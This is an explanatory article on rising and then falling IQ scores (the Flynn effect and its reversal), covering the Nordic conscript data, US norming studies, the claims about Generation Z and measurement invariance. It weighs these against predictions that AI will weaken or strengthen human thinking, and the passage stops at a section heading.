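# What rising and then falling IQ scores imply for predictions that AI will change human thinking

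## What IQ scores measure and what is predicted of AI

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score on a set of mental tests, scaled so that the average person of a given age gets 100. Through most of the twentieth century, each birth cohort (the people born in the same year or span of years) tended to score higher than earlier ones. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a New Zealand researcher who documented it. Average scores have since stalled or fallen in several rich countries. A fall is called a reversal, or a negative or reverse Flynn effect.

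People now cite both the rise and the fall in IQ scores in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect that people who let chatbots think for them will get worse at thinking. Others expect that cheap, always-available AI tutors will make people better at thinking than any earlier generation. Almost all IQ data predate chatbots, so anyone who cites them for either view is reasoning from older changes to a new one.

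### From raw answers to an IQ

A typical IQ test consists of around ten subtests. In one the test-taker explains what words mean; in others they do sums in their head, complete a pattern of figures, or match symbols against the clock. The raw result is a count of points, which means little until there is something to compare it with. So the publisher gives the test to a large sample that represents the population, age group by age group. This step is norming. The publisher then sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people spread around the average, at 15 points. In its simplest form the conversion is

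IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average raw score) / SD of raw scores,

where the average and the SD come from the norming sample of the same age. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of any age group fall between 85 and 115.

An IQ therefore shows how a person scored relative to others of the same age. *Rising Scores on IQ tests* gives the example of the WISC, a widely used children's test. The average eight-year-old gets a higher raw score on it than the average seven-year-old, but both have an IQ of 100.

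The same arithmetic hides change between cohorts. Suppose children in some country get steadily better at the test over twenty years. The publisher then brings out a new edition, norms it on a new sample and sets that sample's average at 100 again. Average IQ was 100 before and is 100 now. The improvement becomes visible only when somebody gives the old test to the new group, and in almost every such comparison, according to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, the new group has averaged well above 100. (Giving one unchanged test to every cohort and comparing raw scores works too.)

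If a group of people averages 100 on a test with new norms and 106 on a test with norms from 20 years earlier, the population has gained 6 points in two decades, or 3 points a decade. Six points is 0.4 SD, enough to put today's average person ahead of about 66% of the earlier sample. The group need not average exactly 100 on the new test, because the calculation uses only the gap between the two scores. A group that averaged 100 on the new test and 98 on the old one would imply a loss of 1 point a decade. This method assumes that both norming samples represented their populations equally well and that the two tests measure the same thing, and either assumption can fail.

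Old norms can do harm when a decision depends on an IQ score. In the United States, a low enough score can spare a convicted murderer from execution. *Secular Changes in Intelligence* (2019), a handbook chapter on the Flynn effect, describes the result as a lottery in which a defendant who scores 68 on a current test lives and one who scores 75 on an obsolete test dies. If scores rise 3 points a decade, norms about 23 years out of date would produce that 7-point gap between defendants of equal ability.

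### What moves when an average moves

People who do well on one IQ subtest tend to do well on the rest, and the general factor, or g, is a statistical measure of this tendency. Psychologists also separate fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as finding the pattern in a set of figures, from crystallised knowledge, meaning learned knowledge and skills such as vocabulary and arithmetic. An IQ score combines the two, so a cohort could improve a great deal at figure puzzles, stay level on vocabulary, and get a higher total without having improved across the board. Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Are Gen Zs Really "Less Smart"?* notes that the twentieth-century gains were larger in fluid reasoning than in crystallised knowledge.

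Specialists disagree about what the gains in IQ scores mean. *How much smarter will we be in 100 years* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), published on a publisher's blog, gives three specialists' answers to the question in its title. Flynn thought that modern life had taught people to take hypothetical questions seriously. He recalled that when young Americans in the 1950s asked their parents "What if you woke up tomorrow and had turned black?", the parents would reply that nobody turns black overnight. Robert Sternberg, a Cornell psychologist and long-standing critic of IQ testing, doubted that people had become smarter in any way that matters, given what they were doing to the climate and to each other. Richard Haier, who studies the brain basis of intelligence, expected neuroscience to find ways of raising intelligence dramatically.

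IQ tests measure unaided ability, because people take them without a phone, a calculator or a friend. They don't measure aided performance, which is what the same person produces with a tool. Preiss and Sternberg (2025), in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, adopt a finer version of this distinction from Gavriel Salomon and David Perkins. Effects "with" a technology appear while somebody is using it. Effects "of" a technology remain in the person afterwards. Effects "through" a technology come about when it reorganises the activity itself, and may take generations. Preiss and Sternberg's example is writing, which let societies store knowledge and, in their account, changed how people handle abstract ideas.

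Cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce mental work, can make people's results with an aid differ from their results without it. Preiss and Sternberg cite a school trial in which students did better at mathematics while they had a chatbot, but after the researchers took it away, they did worse than classmates who had never had one.

Much of the optimistic talk about AI and IQ concerns only how well people perform with AI's help. Max Levchin, the chief executive of the lending company Affirm, argued in an interview that AI is raising the average IQ, at least for people who are online. *What Happens If AI Actually Makes Us All Smarter?* (Harvey, 2025) illustrates the idea with shoppers whose AI assistants spot hidden fees and fake reviews. Those shoppers may well make better decisions, but an IQ test would not detect the improvement unless the examiner let them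 use the assistant, and the score would then largely reflect the assistant's ability.

### The case that AI will weaken thinking

In *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence*, Sternberg (2024) argues that generative AI weakens human thinking, and links this argument to the Flynn effect. Sternberg applies the rule for muscles, "use it or lose it", to mental ability. People build ability by working on problems slightly beyond their present level, and they lose it when they stop. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text and other content on request, can do that work for them. Sternberg thinks the damage has already begun and that most people will not notice it, because they adjust their standards to what they have.

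Sternberg gives everyday examples: middle-school children are rusty at long division, people leave spelling to the spell-checker, and schools no longer teach cursive. Sternberg also cites the steepest drop on record in American foreign-language enrolments, connecting it with machine translation while allowing that the causes are "varied and complex". Chatbots cannot explain that drop, because it ran from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

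From these cases Sternberg moves to creativity, and suggests by analogy that "a sort of reverse" Flynn effect may follow, with creativity declining "through circumstances we could control but choose not to". Sternberg offers no creativity test with norms from successive cohorts, which could show such a decline. The Flynn effect itself is a rise in IQ scores, which Sternberg had declined eight years earlier to call a rise in intelligence.

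Sternberg's *Does AI increase cognitive abilities*, from January 2026, lists six possible effects of AI on the number of gifted people. AI might change nothing, make more people gifted, make more people merely look gifted, cause gifted people to lose their abilities, or take over the jobs they trained for, so that their gifts go unrecognised. Sternberg adopts the remaining possibility, that the effect depends on how people use AI. They may extend their ability to do higher-level thinking if they use AI as a support, but may lose it if they let AI do that thinking for them.

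This is only a partial retreat from Sternberg's 2024 position. He still writes that people are giving up their abilities now, and in support he cites the work of Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, who found that adults in mentally demanding jobs keep and develop their cognitive skills better than adults in undemanding ones. To the objection that every earlier aid from the pencil onwards drew similar complaints, he replies that those aids took over lower-level work that supports thinking, while generative AI takes over some of the thinking.

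Another objection is that unaided ability hardly matters if AI is always available. Sternberg replies that this depends on how quickly a person must think. Someone asked a hard question in a job interview or after a speech must answer at once, with no time to consult a chatbot and check its answer. On a project that lasts weeks, AI can help a great deal. But Sternberg warns that people may judge their ability by what they produce with AI, and so fail to notice if their own thinking weakens.

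Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), AI researchers at the University of Copenhagen, share the worry but support it differently. In *Brainrot*, they say they want their own field to treat deskilling, the loss of skill through over-reliance, as a safety risk. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found that 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health, and none with deskilling. This count measures how much the field neglects the subject, and they rely on other people's studies for evidence of the harm itself.

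### The case that AI will strengthen thinking

The most developed argument on this side is about tutoring. Sal Khan, founder of the online learning nonprofit Khan Academy, made it in a talk summarised in Khan Academy's *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk*. Khan said AI could bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student a personal tutor. His argument rests on a 1984 study by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported that one-to-one tutoring improved students' performance by two standard deviations. A gain of that size would lift an average student above about 98% of students without a tutor. Schools could never afford a human tutor for each child, and Khan proposes using software to remove that cost. Khan Academy built its tutor, Khanmigo, to find the misconception behind a mistake and ask questions about it without giving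 the answer.

Bloom's gain of two standard deviations would equal 30 points on the IQ scale, but he measured what students learned in the subject their tutors taught. Tutoring would raise general ability only if there were also transfer, the spread of a gain from a practised task to other tasks. This is plausible, because the causes of rising IQs that Flynn listed in 2016 included more years of schooling and more adults in the home for each child, and a good tutor for every child would provide something close to both.

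Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher who once led Tesla's self-driving work and now runs an education company. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that most people stop learning because the material is too hard or too easy for them. His human Korean tutor had worked out what he understood within a short conversation, then set problems at just the right level. With such a tutor for every subject, Karpathy expects ordinary people to speak five languages and know the basics of a whole undergraduate curriculum. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, compared this to weightlifting, where systematic training lets many people do what almost nobody could a century ago, and Karpathy agreed. Karpathy also said that no AI model could yet teach like that, and that he fears a future in which humans are idle and helpless. Harvey reports a forecast by Joe Liemandt of Alpha School, a school built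 around AI tutoring, that within five to ten years a tablet costing under $1,000 will teach any child all they need academically in two hours a day.

Karpathy and Sternberg hold much the same theory of learning. Both compare the mind to a muscle and think it grows by working on problems slightly above its current level. They disagree about what people will do when a machine can either provide that exercise or let them avoid it.

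In *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a 2026 story from the education news outlet Chalkbeat, published by WSB-TV, Khan conceded that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for many students because they seldom used it. Khan compared it to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for pupils to come and ask, and said, "Some will; most won't." The story also calls Bloom's study controversial. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan says the first version changed learning less than hoped but rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring has failed. Khan Academy has since built the tutor into its practice problems, where it prompts students to explain their reasoning without waiting for them to ask. Khan calls the aim "cognitive onloading". The forecast still stands, but with a condition it lacked in 2023, that somebody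 has to design the tool so that students do the work.

### Three ways to argue from the IQ record

Writers in this dispute use the rise and fall of IQ scores in three ways, and sometimes shift from one to another within a paragraph.

One way to predict future IQ scores is to assume that their recent fall will continue, a prediction that need not involve AI. The blogger arturoh, for example, opens *The Cognitive Telescope* with *Idiocracy*, a film in which a man of average IQ wakes after 500 years as the cleverest person alive. People once made the same assumption about rising scores. Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* calculated that people at the end of this century would score nearly 30 points higher than people today if the Flynn effect continued. Flynn thought the rise could not continue, because schooling, family size and demanding work can each change only so far.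 To predict a further fall, a forecaster needs evidence that the fall is real, that it is still happening, and that its causes will persist.

Another way is to treat AI as the next in a line of technologies. In the newspaper column *Are we getting dumber?*, Lowry (2026) describes a drop in teenagers' scores on an international school test as "the Flynn effect in reverse" and points out that it overlaps with smartphones, social media and the rise of AI. This argument needs evidence that the earlier technologies caused some of the decline and that AI resembles them in whatever respect did the harm. A chatbot that writes a pupil's essay may have little in common with a phone that interrupts the pupil's reading.

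The IQ record can also be used to show that the environment can change a whole population's average. *Secular Changes in Intelligence* argues that the gains revealed a power in the environment that researchers had not appreciated. This argument requires evidence that people's abilities changed, not just the tests or the mix of people who took them, and that the cause was how people lived rather than their genes. It makes large effects from AI believable but does not show whether they would be good or bad for thinking. Khan and Sternberg could cite it equally well, so choosing between them would require evidence about AI itself.

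## How scores rose and where they fell

### A century of gains

Psychologists noticed rising test scores decades before most of them believed the rise was real. According to Pietschnig and Voracek's *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), researchers in the 1930s and 1940s mostly blamed unrepresentative samples or statistical flaws. Flynn changed that with two papers. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), he gathered studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer IQ test, and he found that each new American norming sample had set a higher standard than the one before. Scores rose 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he found gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation.

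Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found gains close to Flynn's American figure. Lisa Trahan and colleagues (2014) combined 285 studies covering about 14,000 people and found a gain of 2.3 points a decade, or 2.9 on modern editions of the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests. Pietschnig and Voracek analyzed 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people, with data from 1909 to 2013. They found an average gain of 2.8 points a decade, or nearly 30 points over the whole period. About nine in ten of the full-scale comparisons showed a gain.

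Scores on fluid tests rose by 4.1 points a decade in this collection and scores on crystallised tests by 2.1. Pietschnig and Voracek fitted lines that could bend, to find the years when the pace changed. Fluid scores rose by 9.3 points a decade from 1924 to 1935, by 2.0 in the years around the Second World War, by 4.3 from then until 1985, and by 2.2 from then until 2013. Crystallised scores rose by 3.0 points a decade from 1962 to 1987, and by only 0.4 from then until 2011.

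The worldwide average score for learned knowledge had almost stopped rising before the World Wide Web existed. Different countries contributed data in different decades, so some of these changes in the rate of gain may reflect the mix of countries. Pietschnig and Voracek thought the slowdown might lead to an end of the gains and perhaps a reversal. Some Nordic countries had already reported a reversal by then.

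Fluid scores have not risen faster than crystallised ones everywhere. Pietschnig and Voracek had earlier found that crystallised gains in German-speaking countries were about as large as fluid gains in English-speaking ones. *To g or Not to g?* (2026), a study of children tested repeatedly between ages 7 and 15, found gains of 3.1 points a decade for verbal IQ and 2.9 for nonverbal IQ, a difference well within the margin of error.

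### Conscripts in Norway, Denmark and Finland

The best evidence of falling scores comes from military records. The Nordic countries have given young men mental tests at conscription since the 1940s and 1950s, and they meant the tests for the great majority of men born each year. When nearly everyone takes the test, a change in who volunteers can't explain a drop in the average.

Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, reviewed 33 papers on these tests. Norwegian conscripts do arithmetic, pick synonyms and complete figure patterns. Their scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall sharply. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell until at least 2009, when the published series ends. Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, with the largest gains among weaker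 scorers, and began to fall in the early 2000s.

A later Danish analysis by Hegelund and colleagues (2021) found gains from the 1940s to the 1980s and stagnation or slight losses in the 1990s. Those decades must be years of birth, because Danish testing began only in 1957. Men born in the 1990s reached the draft board around 2010, so the finding is consistent with scores falling, or at least no longer rising, after 2000. In Sweden, spatial scores rose strongly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, while verbal scores did not change.

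These short group tests measure much the same thing as a full IQ test. Total scores correlate with scores on the WAIS, the most widely used adult IQ test, at 0.82 for Danish conscripts and 0.72 for Norwegian conscripts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For Finland, Wahlkrantz and Melin found only one reliability figure and no other study of the test's quality. They advise caution with all such data because armies keep the questions secret and publish little about how well the tests work. The Danish, Norwegian and Finnish tests have barely changed in decades, which makes raw scores easy to compare, but an old word list may no longer be a fair test of vocabulary.

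The military records have two other limits. For most of their history, they cover only men. Armies also need fewer recruits now, and in Norway about 15% of each cohort completes service. If an army stops testing people it is unlikely to call up, its average score no longer describes the whole cohort.

### Conflicting evidence from the United States

The United States has no comparable register. Its best-known evidence of a fall comes from a website where volunteers answer questions about their personality and abilities. Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon (2023) analysed answers from 394,378 American adults who visited it between 2006 and 2018. According to ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?*, the test covered abstract patterns, letter and number series, verbal reasoning, and the mental rotation of three-dimensional objects. Scores fell on the first three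 and rose on rotation. Dworak told New York magazine that she was so surprised by the result that she spent weeks rechecking the code.

The main weakness of this sample is that nobody controlled who took part, and its size does little to fix this. Suppose that in one year 30% of visitors come from a group that averages 110 and the rest average 100. The overall average is 103. If the first group's share later drops to 10%, the overall average falls 2 points to 101, although neither group's average has changed. Researchers can adjust for age and education, which they record, but not for why people came to the site or how hard they tried.

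The newest American norms suggest that IQ scores are still rising, but more slowly than expected. The publisher of the WAIS normed the fifth edition, the WAIS-5, on 2,020 people between February 2023 and January 2024. It also gave 186 people aged 16 to 90 both the new edition and the previous one, which was normed in 2007–2008. About half took the old test first, so that practice would not favour either edition. In *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) compared the results. People scored higher against the old norms, but the gap implied a gain of only 1.2 points a decade, where the researchers had expected about 3.

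This matters for the death-penalty cases described earlier. Under American guidelines, psychologists should subtract 0.3 points from a score for each year that the test's norms are out of date. For a person who took the 2008 edition in 2023, the correction is nearly 5 points, but it would be about 2 at the new rate.

*Digging In* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, Trudel, Winter and Kaufman, breaks the total into its parts. Among the 186 people, all five main ability scores rose, by 1.0 to 1.7 points a decade. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true values that fit the data, all lie above zero and below 3 points a decade, so scores in this sample clearly kept rising, but more slowly than before. Two of the seventeen subtests the team could compare fell by more than chance would easily explain. Both involve short-term memory, one for symbols and one for mixed letters and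 numbers.

These results are hard to reconcile with the website's. Scores on matrix reasoning, in which people complete an abstract pattern, rose by 2.2 points a decade on the WAIS between 2008 and 2023. On the website, scores for the same kind of puzzle fell between 2006 and 2018. The website's visitors may have changed or made less effort. Real scores may also have fallen until 2018 and then recovered, though nothing else suggests this. Although the WAIS comparison is small, it probably deserves more weight on the direction of change, because each person took both tests, so an unusual group of participants would affect both scores in much the same way.

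The WAIS comparison shows only the total change between two dates, a gain of under 2 points over fifteen years. Scores could have risen steadily during that time, or they could have risen by 3 points until 2018 and then fallen by more than 1.

Other American data suggest that the trend depends on age and ability. Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jonathan Platt and colleagues that compared the pattern-test scores of more than 10,000 adolescents over a period ending in the early 2000s. Scores hardly changed overall, but thirteen-year-olds gained 2.3 points a decade while eighteen-year-olds lost about 1.7. People with IQs above 130 gained, while those with IQs below 70 lost. *The (reverse) Flynn effect!*, from Humboldt University of Berlin, summarises a comparison of adults aged 45 to 65 in 16 countries, in which memory for events improved across birth cohorts in some countries and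 declined in others, notably the United States.

### Where scores are still rising

IQ scores have recently risen faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. King's College London's *Intelligence test meta-analysis supports Flynn effect* reports an analysis of results published between 1950 and 2014 on Raven's matrices, a widely used pattern test. Its main finding was an accelerated rise in low-income countries. Pietschnig and Voracek cite a particularly steep rise in rural Kenya, where scores increased by some 25 points between 1984 and 1998, or about 1.8 points a year. If such countries are catching up, a world average could keep rising while scores fall in several rich countries.

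Scores have also kept rising in some rich countries. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) cites representative Austrian samples covering up to 19 years, in which scores rose on every subtest that had kept measuring the same thing. The paper's own data are much weaker. They come from 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, recruited between 1992 and 2016, who had all passed a demanding selection. Most scores rose, though verbal analogies fell by 3 points a decade. Scores on one arithmetic subtest rose by 24 points a decade, faster than in any of the 271 samples that Pietschnig and Voracek collected. A change in whom the air force recruited probably explains this better than a change in Austrians generally.

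Older Europeans have also scored higher than earlier generations. *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, by SHARE-ERIC, which runs a large European survey of ageing, reports that some gains remained after researchers allowed for other explanations, such as small age differences between the groups. The evidence was strongest for verbal fluency, usually measured by how many words of a given kind a person can name in a minute. These gains show little about the young, since someone aged 65 in 2005 left school around the 1950s.

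In Spain, Roberto Colom and colleagues (2023) compared university freshmen in 1991 and 2022. According to Trudel and colleagues' summary, the later students did better at abstract reasoning, vocabulary and quantitative reasoning, and worse at mental rotation and rote calculation. This is nearly the reverse of the American website's pattern, where only rotation scores rose. University students are a selected group, and the selection may have changed in thirty years, so neither the gains nor the losses are strong evidence about Spaniards in general.

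The table sets the main recent results side by side.

| Place | Years | What changed | Who took the tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | From the mid-1990s | Arithmetic and vocabulary fell | Most young men | Wahlkrantz and Melin |
| Finland | 1997–2009 | Conscript test scores fell | Most young men | Wahlkrantz and Melin |
| Denmark | From the early 2000s | Conscript test scores fell | Most young men | Wahlkrantz and Melin |
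| United States | 2006–2018 | Three reasoning scores fell; mental rotation rose | 394,378 online volunteers | ScienceAlert |
| United States | 2008–2023 | Full IQ rose 1.2 points a decade | 186 people aged 16–90 | Winter and colleagues |
| United States | 2013–2023 | Full IQ rose 1.2 points a decade | 98 sixteen-year-olds | Winter and colleagues |
| Spain | 1991 and 2022 | Reasoning and vocabulary rose; rotation and calculation fell | University freshmen | Trudel and colleagues |
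| Austria | Up to 19 years | All comparable subtests rose | Representative samples | Oberleiter and colleagues |

*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a conference abstract from Pietschnig and Voracek's university in Vienna, describes a larger synthesis, still under way, of more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025. The average change ranges from a loss of 1.1 points a decade to a gain of 3.0, depending on the ability. On these figures, a single "IQ trend" for a country can be misleading, because it depends on which abilities the test covers.

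### The claim that Generation Z is the first to score lower

The US Senate Commerce Committee heard the argument about falling scores on 15 January 2026. Its announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Screen Time Hearing*, lists four witnesses, including Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who writes about education. He opened by saying, "Our kids are less cognitively capable than we were at their age." FOX 13 News' *Doctors warn Senate that Gen Z cognitively underperformed previous generation* reported the message that Generation Z, usually defined as people born from 1997 to 2012, is the first generation to do worse than the one before it.

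In the countries with the most complete data, conscripts' scores were falling well before anyone from Generation Z sat the test, so Generation Z was not the first generation to show a decline. Men take these tests at about 18 or 19. The Norwegians whose scores began to fall after the mid-1990s were born in the late 1970s, and the Finns tested between 1997 and 2009 were born between about 1978 and 1991. Nearly all of them belong to Generation X or the Millennials.

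Horvath's explanation also fits the dates poorly. *Written Testimony* puts the turn in the mid-2000s and connects it with the spread of computers in classrooms, but scores began falling about a decade earlier in Norway and several years earlier in Finland. Classroom computers might have made a later decline worse, but they can't explain how the Nordic declines began, or a decline in memory among Americans who were already middle-aged. The falling results of school tests such as PISA, which Horvath also cites, need separate treatment.

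Horvath's summary lists attention among the abilities that have declined, but his supporting references include a meta-analysis whose title describes better attention scores between 1990 and 2021. According to Scientific American's *People Pay Attention Better Today Than 30 Years Ago*, the researchers found that adults had become better at concentrating.

The written testimony does not cite *Digging In*, but Horvath used the paper some weeks later in *I Told the Senate Gen-Z is Less Cognitively Capable* (2026), an essay defending his claim. He relies on its second sample, 98 sixteen-year-olds who took both the WAIS-5 and the WISC-V, the children's test normed in 2013. Against the older norms, these teenagers did better in fluid reasoning, by 3.0 points a decade, and in processing speed, by 2.1. They did worse in verbal comprehension, by 1.2, and in working memory, the ability to hold and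 rearrange information in the mind, by 1.8. Horvath takes this to mean that young people still cope when they can see a task's structure, as in a picture puzzle, but struggle when they must build the structure in their heads.

That might be true, but 98 teenagers are too few to establish it. Horvath calls the declines "significant". In statistics, a significant result is one that chance would rarely produce, and none of these declines meets that standard. The interval for verbal comprehension runs from a loss of 2.6 points a decade to a gain of 0.2, and the interval for working memory runs from a loss of 3.9 to a gain of 0.3. Scores fell on six of the seventeen subtests, and the intervals for all six include zero. The verbal decline is close to significant, and a larger sample might well confirm it. The gains in fluid reasoning and processing speed are statistically significant.

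The comparison has several problems. Sixteen is the top of the age range for one test and the bottom for the other, and the two measure working memory with partly different tasks. A more basic problem is that the WISC-V norms for this age come from people who were sixteen in 2013, born around 1997. The study therefore compares younger members of Generation Z with its oldest members. It can't show how today's teenagers compare with their parents at the same age, which is the comparison Horvath made to the Senate.

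That comparison requires older data. Pietschnig and Voracek's figures imply that the average fluid score rose by about 6 points worldwide between 1985 and 2013, while crystallised scores barely changed. These figures can't establish whether American teenagers in 2026 score lower than their parents did at the same age, but they give no evidence of a general decline since the parents' youth.

Horvath also writes that well-designed studies have put the drop at "as much as six to eight points per decade". The steepest fall in any of Pietschnig and Voracek's samples was 7.6 points a decade, but falls that large were extreme, and most results were gains. Horvath does accept that IQ measures something closer to skill at school than intelligence itself, and that we therefore cannot say Generation Z is less intelligent than Millennials.

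Trudel and colleagues are more careful than the people who have used their work. They list the small samples and wide intervals among its limitations. They say they are speculating about causes, and they name the pandemic, which closed schools when these teenagers were about 13, along with phones, social media and AI.

### Why AI cannot have started the fall

Generative AI cannot have started the declines in IQ scores, because they began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Norwegian scores had peaked more than 25 years earlier, Finnish scores began to fall in 1997, and Danish scores began to fall in the early 2000s. The American decline appears in website data that end in 2018.

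The true gap is longer than the test dates suggest, because conscripts' scores reflect their whole upbringing. A Norwegian who took the test in 1995 was born around 1976 and went to primary school in the 1980s. Whatever held his cohort back must have acted during those primary school years or in his teens, unless the test had become outdated.

AI could still worsen a decline that something else began, but testing this requires scores from after 2022, and there are few. The WAIS-5 norms are the most useful because the publisher collected them between three and fourteen months after ChatGPT appeared. They show a small gain in overall IQ since 2008. But ChatGPT was available for only the last year of that fifteen-year interval, and most of the 186 people behind the main estimate had finished their education long before. The norms could therefore have revealed only a very large and sudden effect,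 and they show none. The Vienna synthesis runs to 2025, but its abstract gives no separate figure for the last three years.

Annual conscript tests would be the natural place to look next. Someone who was 13 when ChatGPT appeared will reach the usual testing age around 2028, so there are no scores yet from people who had chatbots throughout adolescence. By then, the scores may also be harder to interpret. Sweden introduced a new test in 2025, which makes comparison with earlier cohorts more difficult. Norway, according to Wahlkrantz and Melin, is exploring unsupervised testing at home, where conscripts could ask a chatbot for the answers. The average score might then rise even if unaided ability was falling.

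## Checks on whether the tests kept measuring the same thing

Scores can fall even when ability doesn't, because tests go out of date. A Norwegian conscript in 2000 might be as good with words as one in 1960, but he will lose points on any word that people stopped using in between. Psychologists therefore check for measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability from different cohorts have the same expected score on each part of a test. Many studies that reported rising or falling IQ did not check for it. In several cases, researchers later checked and found that the test did not meet this condition.

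### The one-factor model

The simplest check assumes that one general ability contributes to every subtest. For each subtest,

subtest score = intercept + loading × ability + error.

Scores and ability are in SDs, and the earlier cohort's average ability is 0. The intercept is the expected score for someone with that average ability. The loading is how much the score rises when ability rises by 1 SD. Error covers everything else, including lucky guesses and skills used only on this subtest.

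Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers infer the loadings from the correlations between subtests. Under this model, the correlation between two subtests is the product of their loadings. If a test has figure puzzles with a loading of 0.8, and word questions and arithmetic problems with loadings of 0.7 each, the figure puzzles should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with each of the other two, and the word questions should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with the arithmetic problems. Researchers work backward from the three correlations to the three loadings.

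Researchers then fit the model to several cohorts at once and add restrictions step by step. First they require each subtest to have the same loading in every cohort, so that it depends on ability to the same degree. Then they require equal intercepts, so that people of equal ability get equal scores. The strictest version also requires the errors to have the same spread. If a restriction makes the model fit much worse, they reject it. They can interpret a change in average scores as a change in ability only if they don't have to reject equal intercepts.

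If ability rises by 0.5 SD from one cohort to the next and nothing else changes, the average score on each subtest should rise by 0.5 times its loading. The table compares these expected gains with an invented set of results.

| Subtest | Loading | Expected change (SD) | Observed change (SD) | Left over (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Words | 0.7 | +0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
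| Sums | 0.7 | +0.35 | −0.10 | −0.45 |

No other single change in general ability would fit all these results either. Ability would have to rise by 0.75 SD to explain the figure scores, stay the same to explain the word scores, and fall by 0.14 SD to explain the sums. Something besides general ability must have moved at least some of the scores. Someone who looked only at the total score would miss this, because they would see an ordinary-looking gain of about 3 IQ points.

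The averages also don't determine how much ability changed. They would be the same if ability stayed level and the intercepts moved by +0.60, 0 and −0.10, or if ability rose by 0.5 SD and the intercepts moved by the amounts in the last column. There are three observed changes but four unknowns (the change in ability and the three intercept shifts), so a researcher has to make an assumption, usually that at least one subtest stayed comparable.

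We also can't tell from a failed check whether the test changed or the people did. If schools stop drilling long division, pupils at every level of general ability will do worse at arithmetic. The intercept for arithmetic will drop, just as it would if the questions had gone out of date.

Researchers can run the same check on single questions by asking whether people of equal ability from different cohorts are equally likely to answer each one correctly. When they aren't, psychologists call this differential item functioning, or item drift. A test can pass at one level and fail at the other. For example, the questions within each subtest may all work the same way across cohorts, while scores on the subtests have shifted relative to each other.

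### The Norwegian military test

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied the check to five intelligence tests that successive cohorts had taken in the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. None was fully comparable across cohorts, so the changes in scores could not have come only from changes in the broad abilities the tests were supposed to measure.

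Norway has a much longer series, from a test its armed forces have given to young men every year since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined this test in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*. Conscripts get 25 minutes for 30 number problems, 20 minutes for 36 figure puzzles and 6 minutes for 54 questions about similar words, according to Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024) in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test*.

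Total scores rose until 1993, mostly because of gains on the figure puzzles. The later fall came mainly from the word and number questions. According to RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary of the paper on a testing company's forum, figure scores have stayed roughly level for a generation, while number scores have dropped below their 1957 level.

Besides comparing cohorts, Nordmo and colleagues used a model in which scores can change over time either through general ability, which should move all three subtests together, or on one subtest without affecting the others. They attribute neither the rise nor the fall to general ability. In *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, the blogger Cremieux reports that, in the paper, the loadings shifted over the years and the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers forced the intercepts to be equal.

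The researchers think the word scores fell because the vocabulary of the 1950s has become outdated. Ole Røgeberg, an economist who has studied the same conscripts, similarly says in Science Norway's *Our IQ is steadily declining* that the foreign words in the test were often more common in the 1950s than they are today. The time limit probably makes this worse. Conscripts have less than seven seconds for each word question, so a half-familiar word can slow them down as well as lose them a mark.

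To explain the number scores, the researchers point to Norwegian schools' shift from hand calculation towards mathematical concepts, and Røgeberg also mentions calculators. Weaker hand calculation is a real loss of skill, even if few people miss it, whereas dated words are a flaw in the test that a newer word list would fix.

Nordmo and colleagues describe the test as unchanged, but Helland-Riise and colleagues write that the number test "has undergone some changes over the years". This is the subtest whose scores ended up below their 1957 level, so revisions may account for part of the fall. Helland-Riise and colleagues also analysed the answers of 113,671 people who took the figure puzzles between 2011 and 2017, and found that the puzzles measure strong performers poorly. If many conscripts already solve nearly all the puzzles, the flat scores since the 1990s could hide a continued rise.

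RiotIQ's summary of the study draws the safer conclusion that nobody can say from these scores whether the young men of 1993 were smarter than their parents or their children. Cremieux goes further and writes that the population has practically not changed, apart from shifts in its make-up. A failed invariance check can't establish that, because it removes a reason to believe general ability changed but doesn't show that it stayed the same.

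Still, the pattern counts against a broad decline. A fall in general ability should have lowered the figure scores along with the others. Those scores stayed level, so if general ability did fall, skill at figure puzzles must have improved by just enough to cancel the loss. That is possible, but the data contain no evidence of it.

### A French decline that came from old questions

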